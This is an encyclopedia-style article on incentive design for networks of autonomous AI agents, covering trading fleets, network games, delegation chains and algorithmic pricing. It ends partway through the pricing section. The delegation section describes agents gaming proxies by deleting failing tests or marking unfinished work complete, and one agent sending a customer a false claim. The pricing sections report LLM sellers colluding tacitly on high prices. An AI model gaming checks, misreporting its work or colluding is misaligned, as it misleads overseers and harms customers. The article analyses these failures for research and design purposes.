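# Incentive Design in Networks of Autonomous AI Agents

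## What counts as an incentive when the agents are machines

Incentive design in networks of autonomous AI agents means setting rewards, payments and rankings so that many AI systems, each acting on its own, produce a result that somebody wants. Most of its theory comes from economics, where it is called mechanism design, and from research on machines that learn by reward. It became a practical concern when companies began letting language models buy, sell and hire without a person approving each step.

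In this field, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards an objective without needing approval for each one. An agent network is a set of agents whose actions affect one another's results through trade, messages, delegation or shared resources. The designer is whoever sets the rewards in the network, such as a platform operator or a developer. An incentive is anything the designer controls that makes one action more rewarding for an agent than another.

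A trading platform called DX Terminal Pro gives a concrete case. For 21 days in February and March 2026 it ran 3,505 agents, all of them copies of one language model, Qwen3-235B. Each agent managed a vault of its owner's real money (ether, a cryptocurrency) in a market of 12 joke currencies. About every five minutes the software handed the model a description of the market, and the model answered with exactly one move: buy, sell or observe. Owners could set five sliders, for risk, trade size and the like, and could write a strategy in plain words. They did not approve the trades. "No human in the loop" means only that: no person stands between the agent's decision and its effect. People still picked the goals and put up the money. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, count 7.5 million calls to the model, or roughly 350,000 a day,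 a pace at which approving each one would have been hopeless. (They work at the laboratory that built the platform, so these are an operator's figures about its own product.)

The vaults formed a network even though they had separate owners. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour. When the laboratory took its measurements, 82 launch-day buyers still held the token, and 89 percent of them were at a loss. Agents can affect one another in this way without exchanging messages, because each purchase moves the price that the next agent sees.

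The platform also charged 2.3 percent on every swap. Buying a token and selling it back therefore cost about 4.5 percent, so trading was better than holding only if the price moved by more than that. This is a clear incentive for a human trader but a less clear one for a language model. The fee shrinks the vault, but it changes what the model does only if the number appears in the text the model reads, if somebody later trains the model on the results, or if the owner moves the money to a different agent. A designer therefore has to know how a payment would affect an agent's behaviour, as well as how large the payment is.

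### Four channels

There are four such routes. The speed comparison here is based mainly on how each one works, because side-by-side measurements are scarce.

Rewards given during training change an agent most deeply. A developer lets the model act, scores what it did, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRAL, a system in which two language-model agents play word games where one side's win is the other's loss, while training updates all the parameters. The models learned to play well and also picked up tactics for solving problems unrelated to the games. It is welcome when reasoning carries over in this way, but a habit of exploiting opponents could presumably carry over too. A new training reward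 affects only the next version of the model. To undo it, the developer must return to a saved earlier version or train again, and a platform that rents its model from another company can often do neither. Training rewards could not change the agents in DX Terminal Pro, because the model was frozen for the whole 21 days.

An objective or payment stated in the agent's context, the text the model reads before it acts, works much faster. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's own staff in December 2025, used this method. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, and at what price. The team then turned each person's answers into standing instructions for that person's agent, as ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports, and the agents struck 186 deals by following them. Editing a line of such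 instructions can change the agent's very next action, and deleting the line returns the agent to its earlier state, except for anything it has since written to memory or agreed to give up.

The weakness of context is that it does not always bite. Barton and his co-authors also studied a second fleet, DXAP, which traded leveraged contracts from June to August 2026, mostly with play money at live prices. When owners there named a level of leverage in their strategy text, the agents followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.836). Yet when the prompt required agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position by force, the exercise did nothing for safety. Agents stated the figure in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, and they took positions of the same size anyway. The ones that stated it lost positions to forced closure more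 often, 5.8 percent of the time against 1.2 percent, which Barton and colleagues put down to aggressive agents being the likelier ones to state it. The two fleets also differed in what happened when text and slider disagreed. In DX Terminal Pro the activity slider held against insistent text. In DXAP the text routinely won. (A slider that caps trading is strictly a constraint, since it takes an action away instead of making it pay less, but owners use both for the same purpose.)

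Rank and reputation influence whoever might hire an agent rather than the agent itself, so an agent with a bad record may get no work even if its software hasn't changed. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace for AI agents. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, adds that they build lasting reputations there without human involvement. The ERC-8004 protocol does something similar across public blockchains, with a registry of feedback that anyone can read.

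An option's place on a list can strongly influence whether a language model chooses it. In DXAP, the screen showed agents the three assets that had gained most. Agents chose the third-place asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not shown (the roughly 95 percent range is 1.49 to 2.06), although the market conditions of the two were statistically the same. The agents were choosing assets rather than other agents, and mostly with play money, so the figure does not transfer directly to a hiring platform, though the mechanism probably does. A designer can rewrite a ranking formula in an afternoon, and the flow of work shifts as soon as the new list appears. Agents' records recover more slowly, because an agent that is no longer visible on the list gets few jobs from which to earn a better score. All of this assumes that the feedback is honest, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*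 (2026) questions for the ERC-8004 registries.

The fourth channel is selection, in which operators copy the agents that score well and drop the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likens training to the growth of a single organism, and likens model selection by developers, users and regulators to evolution. Selection changes the population with each round of copying, even if no individual agent changes. The rounds can be short if software does the copying. Operators can bring back discarded prompts and model versions if they kept them, but otherwise have to start again.

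### Three agents and a shared pool

A small game, which economists call a public-goods game, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Three agents each hold 1 unit. Each can put its unit into a common pool or keep it. The platform multiplies whatever is in the pool by 1.5 and pays it out in equal shares, to contributors and withholders alike. Every contributed unit thus returns 0.5 to each of the three agents, and an agent ends with

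1 − c + 0.5 × (number of contributions),

where c is 1 if the agent contributed and 0 if it did not.

| Agents contributing | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

Collective welfare is the sum, or some other stated combination, of the results for everyone the designer counts. Full contribution gives the highest sum, 4.5, and each contribution adds half a unit. The choice of combination can change how outcomes rank. A designer who judges by the worst-off agent would still put full contribution first, but would prefer no contributions (everyone at 1) to a single one (the contributor at 0.5), while a designer who uses the sum would prefer the single contribution.

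An externality is an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own reward doesn't include. An agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. The other two agents gain 0.5 each, and their combined gain of 1 is the externality.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to withholding raises its payoff from 1.5 to 2. Hao and colleagues call the most an agent can gain by such a switch its deviation gain, which here is 0.5. If nobody contributes, an agent that starts contributing alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.5, so the deviation gain is zero and universal withholding is an equilibrium. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect.

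An equilibrium shows what self-interest favors, but a given language model may not act accordingly. Hao and colleagues cite work in which language models reason their way into patterns that differ from the textbook ones. Still, researchers have measured both free-riding and collusion in language-model agents, so self-interested behavior is more than a theoretical worry.

It also does not require an agent that thinks about payoffs. In any mixed group in the table, a withholder scores 1 unit more than a contributor. Suppose an operator starts with one withholder and two contributors, and after each round replaces a lowest scorer with a copy of a highest scorer. In the first round the withholder scores 2 and each contributor scores 1, so the operator replaces a contributor with a second withholder. The two withholders then score 1.5 each and the remaining contributor scores 0.5, so the operator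 replaces that one too. All three now score 1, and copying the highest scorer has reduced total welfare from 4 to 3. The outcome also depends on the agents being selected. Hammond et al. describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 percent, while GPT-4 populations started near 70 percent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 percent.

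The last term is proxy, the measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of what the designer wants. Suppose the platform offers a bonus of 0.6 for each contribution. An agent that contributes loses 0.5 but gains 0.6, so the dilemma disappears. Suppose, however, that the platform cannot see the pool directly and pays for each *report* of a contribution. An agent can then file a report, keep its unit, and collect the bonus without losing the 0.5. If all three agents do this, each ends with 1.6 and the records show full contribution, but the pool is empty and the platform has paid 1.8 in bonuses.

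A designer chooses the rule that turns actions into reward, but not the actions themselves. The designer must look for a rule under which the action that is best for each agent also maximises collective welfare. Hao and colleagues write this as maximising expected welfare on the condition that no agent gains by departing alone from the intended behaviour, a condition economists call incentive compatibility. Economists often add a second condition, budget balance, meaning that payments to and from the agents sum to zero, so the system needs no outside subsidy. The bonus of 0.6 fails this second condition even when every report is true.

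### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Incentive compatibility guards against one agent deviating alone, but not against several deviating together. It also doesn't help agents that share a goal but still get in each other's way. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent networks into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

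Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. One experiment paired a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on American driving rules, under which a driver pulls to the right for an ambulance, with a copy trained on Indian rules, under which the driver pulls to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both models already aimed to let the ambulance through, so a larger reward for doing so would not have helped without a common convention for which way to pull over.

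The paper defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when agents' objectives differ but overlap. The frontier is the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Three withholders who get 1 each are in conflict by this definition, since all three could have had 1.5. A lone withholder among contributors doesn't count as conflict, even though total welfare drops from 4.5 to 4, because every alternative leaves the withholder with less than its 2. A designer who cares about total welfare therefore has to watch for free-riding that this definition doesn't count as conflict.

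In collusion, the failure is the cooperation itself, which benefits the agents at the expense of others or of the designer's purpose. The classic case is sellers who keep prices high together. If the three agents were sellers and the "contribution" was a promise not to undercut each other, the table could stay the same, but the top row would be the worst one for customers. Whether 4.5 is a success depends on whose interests the designer counts. Nobody has to intend collusion. According to the paper, a pricing system may learn to collude simply because it is profitable.

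They also expect miscoordination to tend to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives differ from the desired outcome, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

### Sandbox economies

The pool game involves three agents on one platform and affects nobody else. Real networks often have no such boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and describes such economies along two dimensions. The first is origin, meaning whether somebody builds the economy on purpose, for instance for safe experiments, or it arises spontaneously as agents spread. The second is permeability, the extent to which the sandbox economy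 and the human economy outside it can affect each other.

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which a government or firm could test a market design before using it. These would be intentional and close to sealed. DXAP's play-money accounts are permeable in one direction only, since they take in live prices but send out no trades. Project Deal was open only to one company's staff, but people handed over real snowboards at the end. DX Terminal Pro, a tournament, was also intentional but highly permeable, with owners putting in 4,984 ether and taking out 4,589.

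Tomašev and colleagues think the present course leads to an unplanned agent economy that is highly permeable to the human one. At the extreme, AI agents would simply take part in the human economy. For a designer, this means that externalities can reach more people. Their warning example is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many attribute to automated traders reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. They suggest that a separate currency for agents might provide some insulation if somebody controls its exchange for ordinary money. They do not recommend complete separation, because an economy that exchanges nothing with people would be of no use to people.

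However, no single designer can set the permeability, because it results from the choices of everyone who connects agents to markets. Changing it therefore takes collective action. A platform that closes its border may well lose business to a rival that keeps its border open, and in that case the platforms face the same problem as the three agents with their pool.

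## Tracing how one reward change spreads through a network

A bonus for one agent also changes what other agents do. The agent that receives it works harder or trades more, which changes what pays best for the agents connected to it, and they then affect their neighbours. A designer with a rough map of who affects whom can estimate the final result before giving the bonus. The usual starting point is the linear-quadratic network game, a model from economics.

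### The linear-quadratic network game

Each agent i chooses an amount of effort, x_i, such as the number of documents it checks in an hour. Its payoff is

b_i x_i − x_i²/2 + β Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j.

Here b_i, the number the designer can change, is agent i's reward per unit of its own effort, whatever the others do. The cost of effort is x_i²/2, so each extra unit of effort adds more to the cost than the last. The rest of the formula describes the spillovers, where g_ij is the strength of agent j's effect on agent i (zero if there is none), Σ_j sums over all the other agents, and β sets the size and direction of spillovers across the network.

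If β is above 0, efforts are strategic complements, meaning that one agent's effort makes its neighbours' effort more worthwhile. For example, a coding agent may get more out of each hour when a testing agent supplies more tests. If β is below 0, efforts are strategic substitutes. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) gives the example of gathering information that neighbours can share, where each agent has less reason to search once another has found something.

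An agent does best at the point where one more unit of effort earns exactly what it costs, which is

x_i = b_i + β Σ_j g_ij x_j.

There is one such equation for every agent. Solving them all together gives the equilibrium:

x = (I − βG)⁻¹b.

In this version x and b are lists with one entry per agent, G is the table of link strengths, and I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals the sum I + βG + β²G² + β³G³ and so on. The term I gives the direct effect of a reward, βG gives the effect on neighbours, and β²G² gives the effect on neighbours of neighbours, including any effect that returns to the agent whose reward changed.

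The sum converges to a finite value only if the effects of later rounds shrink toward zero, which happens exactly when |β| times the spectral radius of G is less than 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of G, and it measures how strongly the network can amplify a pattern of effort in one step. If all links have strength 1, a designer can instead multiply |β| by the largest number of links that any agent has. A result below 1 guarantees stability, but a network can fail this test and still be stable.

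### Three agents in a line

Suppose agent 2 has links of strength 1 to agents 1 and 3, which have no link to each other, and β = 0.4. The spectral radius of this network is √2, and 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57, which is below 1, so the network is stable.

The designer now raises b by 0.5 for the middle agent. Agent 2 first adds 0.5 units of effort. Each end agent responds with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Agent 2 then has two neighbours working harder and adds another 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.16, to which each end agent responds with 0.064, and so on in shrinking steps. The table gives the final changes, along with those for a bonus to agent 1 and for the same network with β = −0.4. (Rounding makes some rows miss their total by 0.01.)

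| β | Who gets the bonus of 0.5 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Agent 2 (middle) | +0.29 | +0.74 | +0.29 | +1.32 |
| 0.4 | Agent 1 (end) | +0.62 | +0.29 | +0.12 | +1.03 |
| −0.4 | Agent 2 (middle) | −0.29 | +0.74 | −0.29 | +0.15 |
| −0.4 | Agent 1 (end) | +0.62 | −0.29 | +0.12 | +0.44 |

When the agents' actions are complements, the middle agent is the better target for the bonus because its two neighbours follow its increase. When they are substitutes, both neighbours cut back, so the same bonus adds little, and a bonus to an end agent adds three times as much. The middle agent's own response is +0.74 in both cases, so a designer who watched only that agent could not tell the two networks apart.

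A rise in total effort can also hide that one agent has stopped working. If every b starts at 1 and β = −0.4, agent 2's effort starts at 0.29 and falls to exactly zero when agent 1 gets the bonus. Total effort still rises, but if agent 2 was checking something that no other agent checks, the designer may well regret the bonus.

The response also grows very quickly as β approaches the stability limit, which is about 0.71 for this line. The bonus to the middle agent adds 1.32 at β = 0.4, 3.9 at β = 0.6 and 60 at β = 0.7. Near the limit, a small error in the estimate of β causes a large error in the forecast.

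### Choosing whom to target

The extra total effort in the table equals the bonus times the agent's Bonacich centrality, a number that depends only on the agent's position. It is a count of all the paths that start at the agent, with longer paths given less weight. With β = 0.4, it is 2.65 for the middle agent and 2.06 for an end agent. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proved that when all agents have the same b, each agent's equilibrium effort is proportional to its centrality. Their model also allows for a uniform rivalry, in which every agent's effort lowers the return to everyone else's, as it might among sellers competing for the same customers. The rivalry lowers total effort but leaves each agent's share unchanged.

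A platform removes an agent from the network when it bans one. The key player is the agent whose removal reduces total effort the most. In the three-agent line with β = 0.4 and every b at 1, total effort is 6.76. Removing the middle agent reduces it to 2, because the two ends no longer have anyone to respond to. Removing an end agent reduces it only to 3.33, so the middle agent is the key player.

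The key player need not be the busiest agent. The paper's example has 11 players, with player 1 bridging two tightly connected groups of five. When spillovers are weak (0.1), the key player is player 2, a well-connected member of one group who also has a link to the bridge. When spillovers are stronger (0.2), player 2 still has the highest centrality (9.17, against 8.33 for the bridge), but removing the bridge does more damage (41.67, against 40.33 for player 2). A designer who wants to remove two players cannot just pick the one whose removal does the most damage and then the next on the list. At 0.2, the best pair to remove is players 2 and 7, which leaves the bridge in place.

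Galeotti and colleagues study a planner who can adjust everyone's b at once, within a budget, to maximise the sum of payoffs. Their method breaks any set of adjustments into patterns for which the resulting changes in effort have the same proportions as the adjustments. The line has three such patterns. With β = 0.4, the changes in effort are 2.30 times the adjustments for the pattern 1 : 1.41 : 1, equal to them for 1 : 0 : −1, and 0.64 times them for 1 : −1.41 : 1. With β = −0.4, the multipliers 2.30 and 0.64 swap.

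With a large budget, the best policy puts nearly all of it into the pattern of reward changes that the network amplifies most. If the agents' efforts are complements, the planner raises all three rewards, the middle one most. If they are substitutes, neighbours' rewards should move in opposite directions, so the planner would raise the reward at the two ends and cut it in the middle (assuming equal rewards at the start, and stopping before the middle agent's effort reaches zero). Giving every agent a bonus in a network of substitutes would lead each agent to work more, which would discourage its neighbours' effort.

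Whether to spread a budget across agents or spend it on one depends on how the cost of a change grows with its size. Galeotti and colleagues assume that the cost is the square of each change, which favours many small changes over one large one. A budget of 0.25 then buys either a single bonus of 0.5 for the middle agent, which raises total effort by 1.32, or changes of about 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25 across the three agents, which raise it by 1.97. If the cost is instead proportional to the size of the change, the best policy under their model is to target one agent.

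Both papers assume that the planner knows G and that agents know the payoffs, choose at the same time and respond exactly as the equation prescribes. Galeotti and colleagues relax only the planner's knowledge of b, and show that average values of b are enough for choosing whom to reward. Ballester and colleagues note that the centrality formula still works for payoffs of other shapes as a first approximation around an equilibrium. It should therefore be more reliable for small changes than for large ones, and language-model populations sometimes respond abruptly.

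No operator starts out knowing G for a fleet of language models, but the equilibrium formula suggests a way to measure how a change in one agent's reward affects effort across the network. The designer raises one agent's reward slightly, waits, and records how much every agent's effort changes. Dividing those changes by the size of the bonus gives one column of (I − βG)⁻¹. Repeating the test for each agent gives the whole matrix, so the designer doesn't need to know β or G separately. The method takes one trial per agent, or more if behaviour is noisy, and works only if the new reward reaches the model.

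### Down a delegation chain

So far the designer has rewarded every agent directly. When agents hire other agents, the designer sets only the first agent's reward, and every agent further down works for whatever the agent above it offers. Economists call the hiring party the principal. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' theory of hiring also fits a language model that hands out subtasks to others.

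The supervising model receives a sub-agent's output but can observe little of how the sub-agent produced it. The text the sub-agent read stays in its context window, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may reveal only some of its reasoning, or none. A sub-agent can therefore misrepresent its abilities before the supervisor picks it, which economists call adverse selection, or take shortcuts on the task afterwards, which they call moral hazard. Agency loss is the gap between the principal's goal and the result.

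A principal can pay only for what it observes, so the proxy changes at every link. An invented software project shows how.

| Who pays whom | What the payer sees | What it pays for | A cheap way to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays lead agent | The program and its test results | Tests passed | Delete the failing tests |
| Lead agent pays coding agent | Code and a summary | Subtasks marked complete | Mark a half-finished subtask complete |
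| Coding agent pays research agent | An answer and a bill | Tokens (fragments of text) processed | Run a cheap model at length |

The company wants reliable software, but no agent in the chain is rewarded for it. If the company doubles the reward for passed tests, the lead agent gains twice as much from getting them passed, even if it has to cheat. The research agent may get more orders, but it still earns the same amount per token and so has no added incentive to be accurate.

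Parts of this table have counterparts in the literature. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) lists deleting a failing test as an example of task success improving because a constraint has weakened. If the reward depends on task success alone, selection will favour such runs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) criticises billing by computation because it gives too little reward for effort that the buyer cannot see, and analyses contracts that pay the agent a share of the result instead. Under these contracts, the agent chooses how much effort to make and which language model to run, and it switches language models when its share crosses a threshold. A rise in the share that stops short of the threshold would not change which one it runs.

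To predict how a change at the top will affect everyone below, the designer has to work from the bottom up. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (2020) does this for a principal who hires managers who hire workers. It first finds how the workers would respond to any contract, then which contracts the managers would offer knowing this, and finally what the principal should offer the managers.

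A small calculation shows how much can be lost on the way. Suppose each unit of effort by the agent at the bottom is worth 1 to the designer, x units cost that agent x²/2, and everyone pays with a share of the value. If the designer hires the agent directly and offers a share s, the agent supplies s units and the designer keeps (1 − s)s. The designer keeps the most by offering half, which leads the agent to supply 0.5 units and leaves the designer 0.25.

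An intermediary between the designer and the agent receives a share s and passes on a share t, so it keeps (s − t)t, which is largest when t is half of s. The designer's best offer is still a half, but only a quarter reaches the agent. Effort falls to 0.25 and the designer keeps 0.125. Each further intermediary halves both figures again. If the designer offers an extra 10 percentage points, the agent receives an extra 5 points through one intermediary or 2.5 through two.

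This intermediary is a pure middleman. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) instead studies one that earns its share by running a selection process to find an agent for the task. It calls the principal's loss from the extra layer the price of double marginalization and derives bounds on it under certain assumptions about the agents' costs. It covers a single intermediary and leaves longer chains to future work.

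A designer can pay for evidence about effort as well as for results. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), agents produce signals that the principal can use to judge other agents, and an agent earns a bonus when its signal agrees with its monitor's. Within the class of contracts the paper studies, the principal never has to pay more in expectation if monitoring runs only downwards, from the principal or a higher layer to a lower one. The extreme case of such a hierarchy is a chain with one agent per layer.

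*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) designs an experiment for a related problem, in which an agent uses its own resources to find information that mainly helps the next agent in line. The experiment separately records whether the information was acquired, passed on and used, which would let a designer find the step where a reward stopped working. The paper also cites a study by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models, acting as principals, preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. In that study, the models' behaviour moved closer to the textbook equilibrium when they deliberated more.

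Better contracts will not fix everything that goes wrong in a chain. Evidence from hand-offs between agents suggests that Rauba and colleagues are too optimistic in holding that hidden information does no harm by itself so long as agents report truthfully and share the principal's goals. *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated office workflows, found that 137 of 146 summaries at the first hand-off dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty. Other content survived much better, with the scope of the task drifting in at most 3.3 percent of cases at any step. In one recorded run, an agent noticed a missing approval and later sent a customer a false claim about it.

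None of that requires an agent to have its own goals. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how agents can pass along the text of a condition but stop treating it as a requirement for going ahead. *MasDrift* (2026) tests for a similar loss, in which an agent further down learns what the user wants done but not what the user has forbidden. A bonus for the final result cannot make that agent respect a restriction it never received. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can put its assigned role ahead of the overall task.

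Incentives still matter, because pressure to deliver affects which messages reach the customer. In the standard version of the approval workflow in *EAIR*, 21 of 30 runs ended with a message to the customer, and 12 of those messages were accurate about the approval. Without time pressure, inaccurate messages fell from 9 to 5, but accurate ones also fell, from 12 to 8. Changing the rule for merging the agents' work did better, with 21 messages sent and 16 of them accurate. The samples are small, but the designer in this case would have gained more from fixing the workflow than from easing the pressure.

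### What agents see of one another

Behaviour can also spread between agents whose payoffs give them no reason to react to each other, as it does among language-model agents who can watch one another. In the pool game of the previous section, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the others contribute. β would therefore be zero in the linear-quadratic formula, which would wrongly predict that a bonus to one such agent doesn't change what the others do.

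Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, play six games of 20 rounds each. Every agent knew its own history and received an anonymous summary of how the group had done in the previous round. They then added observation links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The agents could not exchange messages. They varied the number of links from 0 to 90, at which point every agent could observe all the others, and ran each setting 12 times. They measured total payoff, weighting earlier rounds slightly more.

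| Game | No links | All 90 links | Rank correlation of welfare with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option or take a safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Guess numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Join a hunt that needs all ten, or take a safe reward | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Contribute to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Contribute to a pool that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
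| Go to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

When agents could see more about their peers, welfare rose or stayed the same in the three games where the individually attractive action also served the group, and fell in the three where it did not. In the shared-pool game, each token contributed returned 0.5 to its contributor and 5 to the group as a whole. Judging from the payoffs, agents gave an average of about 13 of their 20 tokens when they could see nobody, and fewer than 6 when they could see everybody. In the bar game, the group with full visibility earned about what it would have if all ten agents had stayed home every night.

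The likely cause is imitation. Ilami and Heydari found in the logs that what an agent saw its peers do predicted how it changed its own action, beyond the general trend in the group. Agents moved towards their peers in five games and away from them in the bar game. Low contributions spread in the shared pool, but imitation could have spread high ones instead, and perhaps would have with a different model.

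The effect also changed direction as links were added. In the threshold game, welfare fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with somewhere between 55 and 70, and then dropped to its lowest point with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spread free-riding but also helped the agents coordinate on reaching the threshold. Results varied most between repetitions in this middle range, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

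Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and changed who could see whom. The arrangement made little difference in the three games where more information was harmless. In the other three, the worst arrangement was always a "barbell", two close-knit groups joined by a narrow bridge, with welfare 13 to 33 percent lower than under the best arrangement. Research on human cooperation would lead us to expect the opposite, because tight clusters can protect cooperators from free-riders. But that protection depends on successful strategies replacing unsuccessful ones, and these agents only adjusted to what they saw. Ilami and Heydari think that each half of the barbell settled into its own harmful behavior and had too little contact with the other half to correct it, though four arrangements are too few to show which feature of the barbell lowered welfare.

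These results all come from one small model, and the experimenters chose the payoffs after pilot runs so that information could affect the results. With only three games on each side, chance alone would produce a split this strong about one time in 20. The payoffs also stayed fixed within each game, so the experiments measure how habits spread along observation links. Nobody has yet measured how far the effect of a bonus to one agent would spread along them. A platform that plans to publish its agents' actions could test this by showing the actions to some groups and hiding them from others before it changes any reward.

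## How rewards for winning go wrong in agent markets

A platform that rewards sellers for profit, sales or attention relies on competition to turn those rewards into low prices and good products. Competition among AI agents can fail to do this. Sellers may earn more by keeping prices high together, making false claims, or answering before anyone else. Traders may earn more by pushing an asset's price away from its value. Researchers have produced all of these outcomes in simulated markets, though the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

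### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices high together without communicating. It depends on the same sellers competing repeatedly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers whose similar products each cost 1 to make. Buyers choose one of the four or buy nothing. The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium of a single round, in which each seller charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. If the four priced as a single monopolist, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20.

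Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it takes most of the customers and earns 0.34, while each rival's profit drops to 0.08. In a one-off market, it would make that cut. In a repeated market, the rivals see the cut and charge 1.33 in the next round, so the undercutter's profit falls to 0.08. It gained 0.14 once but loses 0.12 in every round of punishment, so after two such rounds it is worse off than if it had kept its price. A seller that expects this response will stay at 2.05.

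Economists call the version in which the punishment never ends a grim trigger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out when collusion should break down. An impatient seller cares more about the one-off gain from undercutting than the later losses. With the profits above, undercutting pays if a seller values a dollar of next round's profit below a cutoff of slightly more than 50 cents this round. Poor information also weakens collusion, because a seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't tell when to punish them.

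The usual measure of collusion is a profit index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. If Lee's sellers earned 0.14 on average, the index would be 0.5. A negative value can mean either that prices are below the competitive level or that they are so high that buyers have left, so interpreting the index also requires looking at prices. In Lee's market, four sellers who all charged more than about 2.71 would earn less than under competition. Calculating the index requires knowledge of costs and demand, which platform operators often lack, although experimenters have it.

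Lee takes the index from Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), who put two pricing programs in a similar market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. They could not communicate but settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, which suggests they were not simply slow to find the competitive price.

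According to Lee, other researchers have shown that prices can look collusive merely because the programs explored too little. Prices also depend on the choice of algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB stayed near the highest price allowed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that Q-learning sellers are less practical outside the laboratory because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them.

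### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments. Each agent had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent rounds and short notes it had written to itself. Nobody told the agents to coordinate, but within a few dozen rounds they were charging more than the competitive price.

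How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the prompt, and even changes that looked harmless made a difference. Keppo and colleagues, reviewing the same experiments, stress that prices stayed above that level under each wording. The agents' notes often included concerns about price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its action.

The time horizon in the prompt has a large effect on the prices agents charge. In experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, Keppo and colleagues told some agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and others to care only about the present. Two agents with the long horizon charged 22 percent above the competitive price, while two with the short horizon charged almost exactly the competitive price. Asking for long-term profit gives an agent a reason to avoid undercutting competitors, though its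 owner may think of the request as ordinary business advice.

How a company connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups. In one, the model sees the raw history of prices, including its rivals', and names a single price every round. In the other, it sees a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, sets the probability of charging each possible price. The second is much cheaper to run because it calls the model less often. Agents in the first set-up could sustain high prices against copies of themselves, even when the cheapest seller took the whole market. Agents in the second moved towards competitive prices. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the prices, but an auditor who reads only the prompt and the model's name could miss the cause of high prices.

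### More sellers and mixed models

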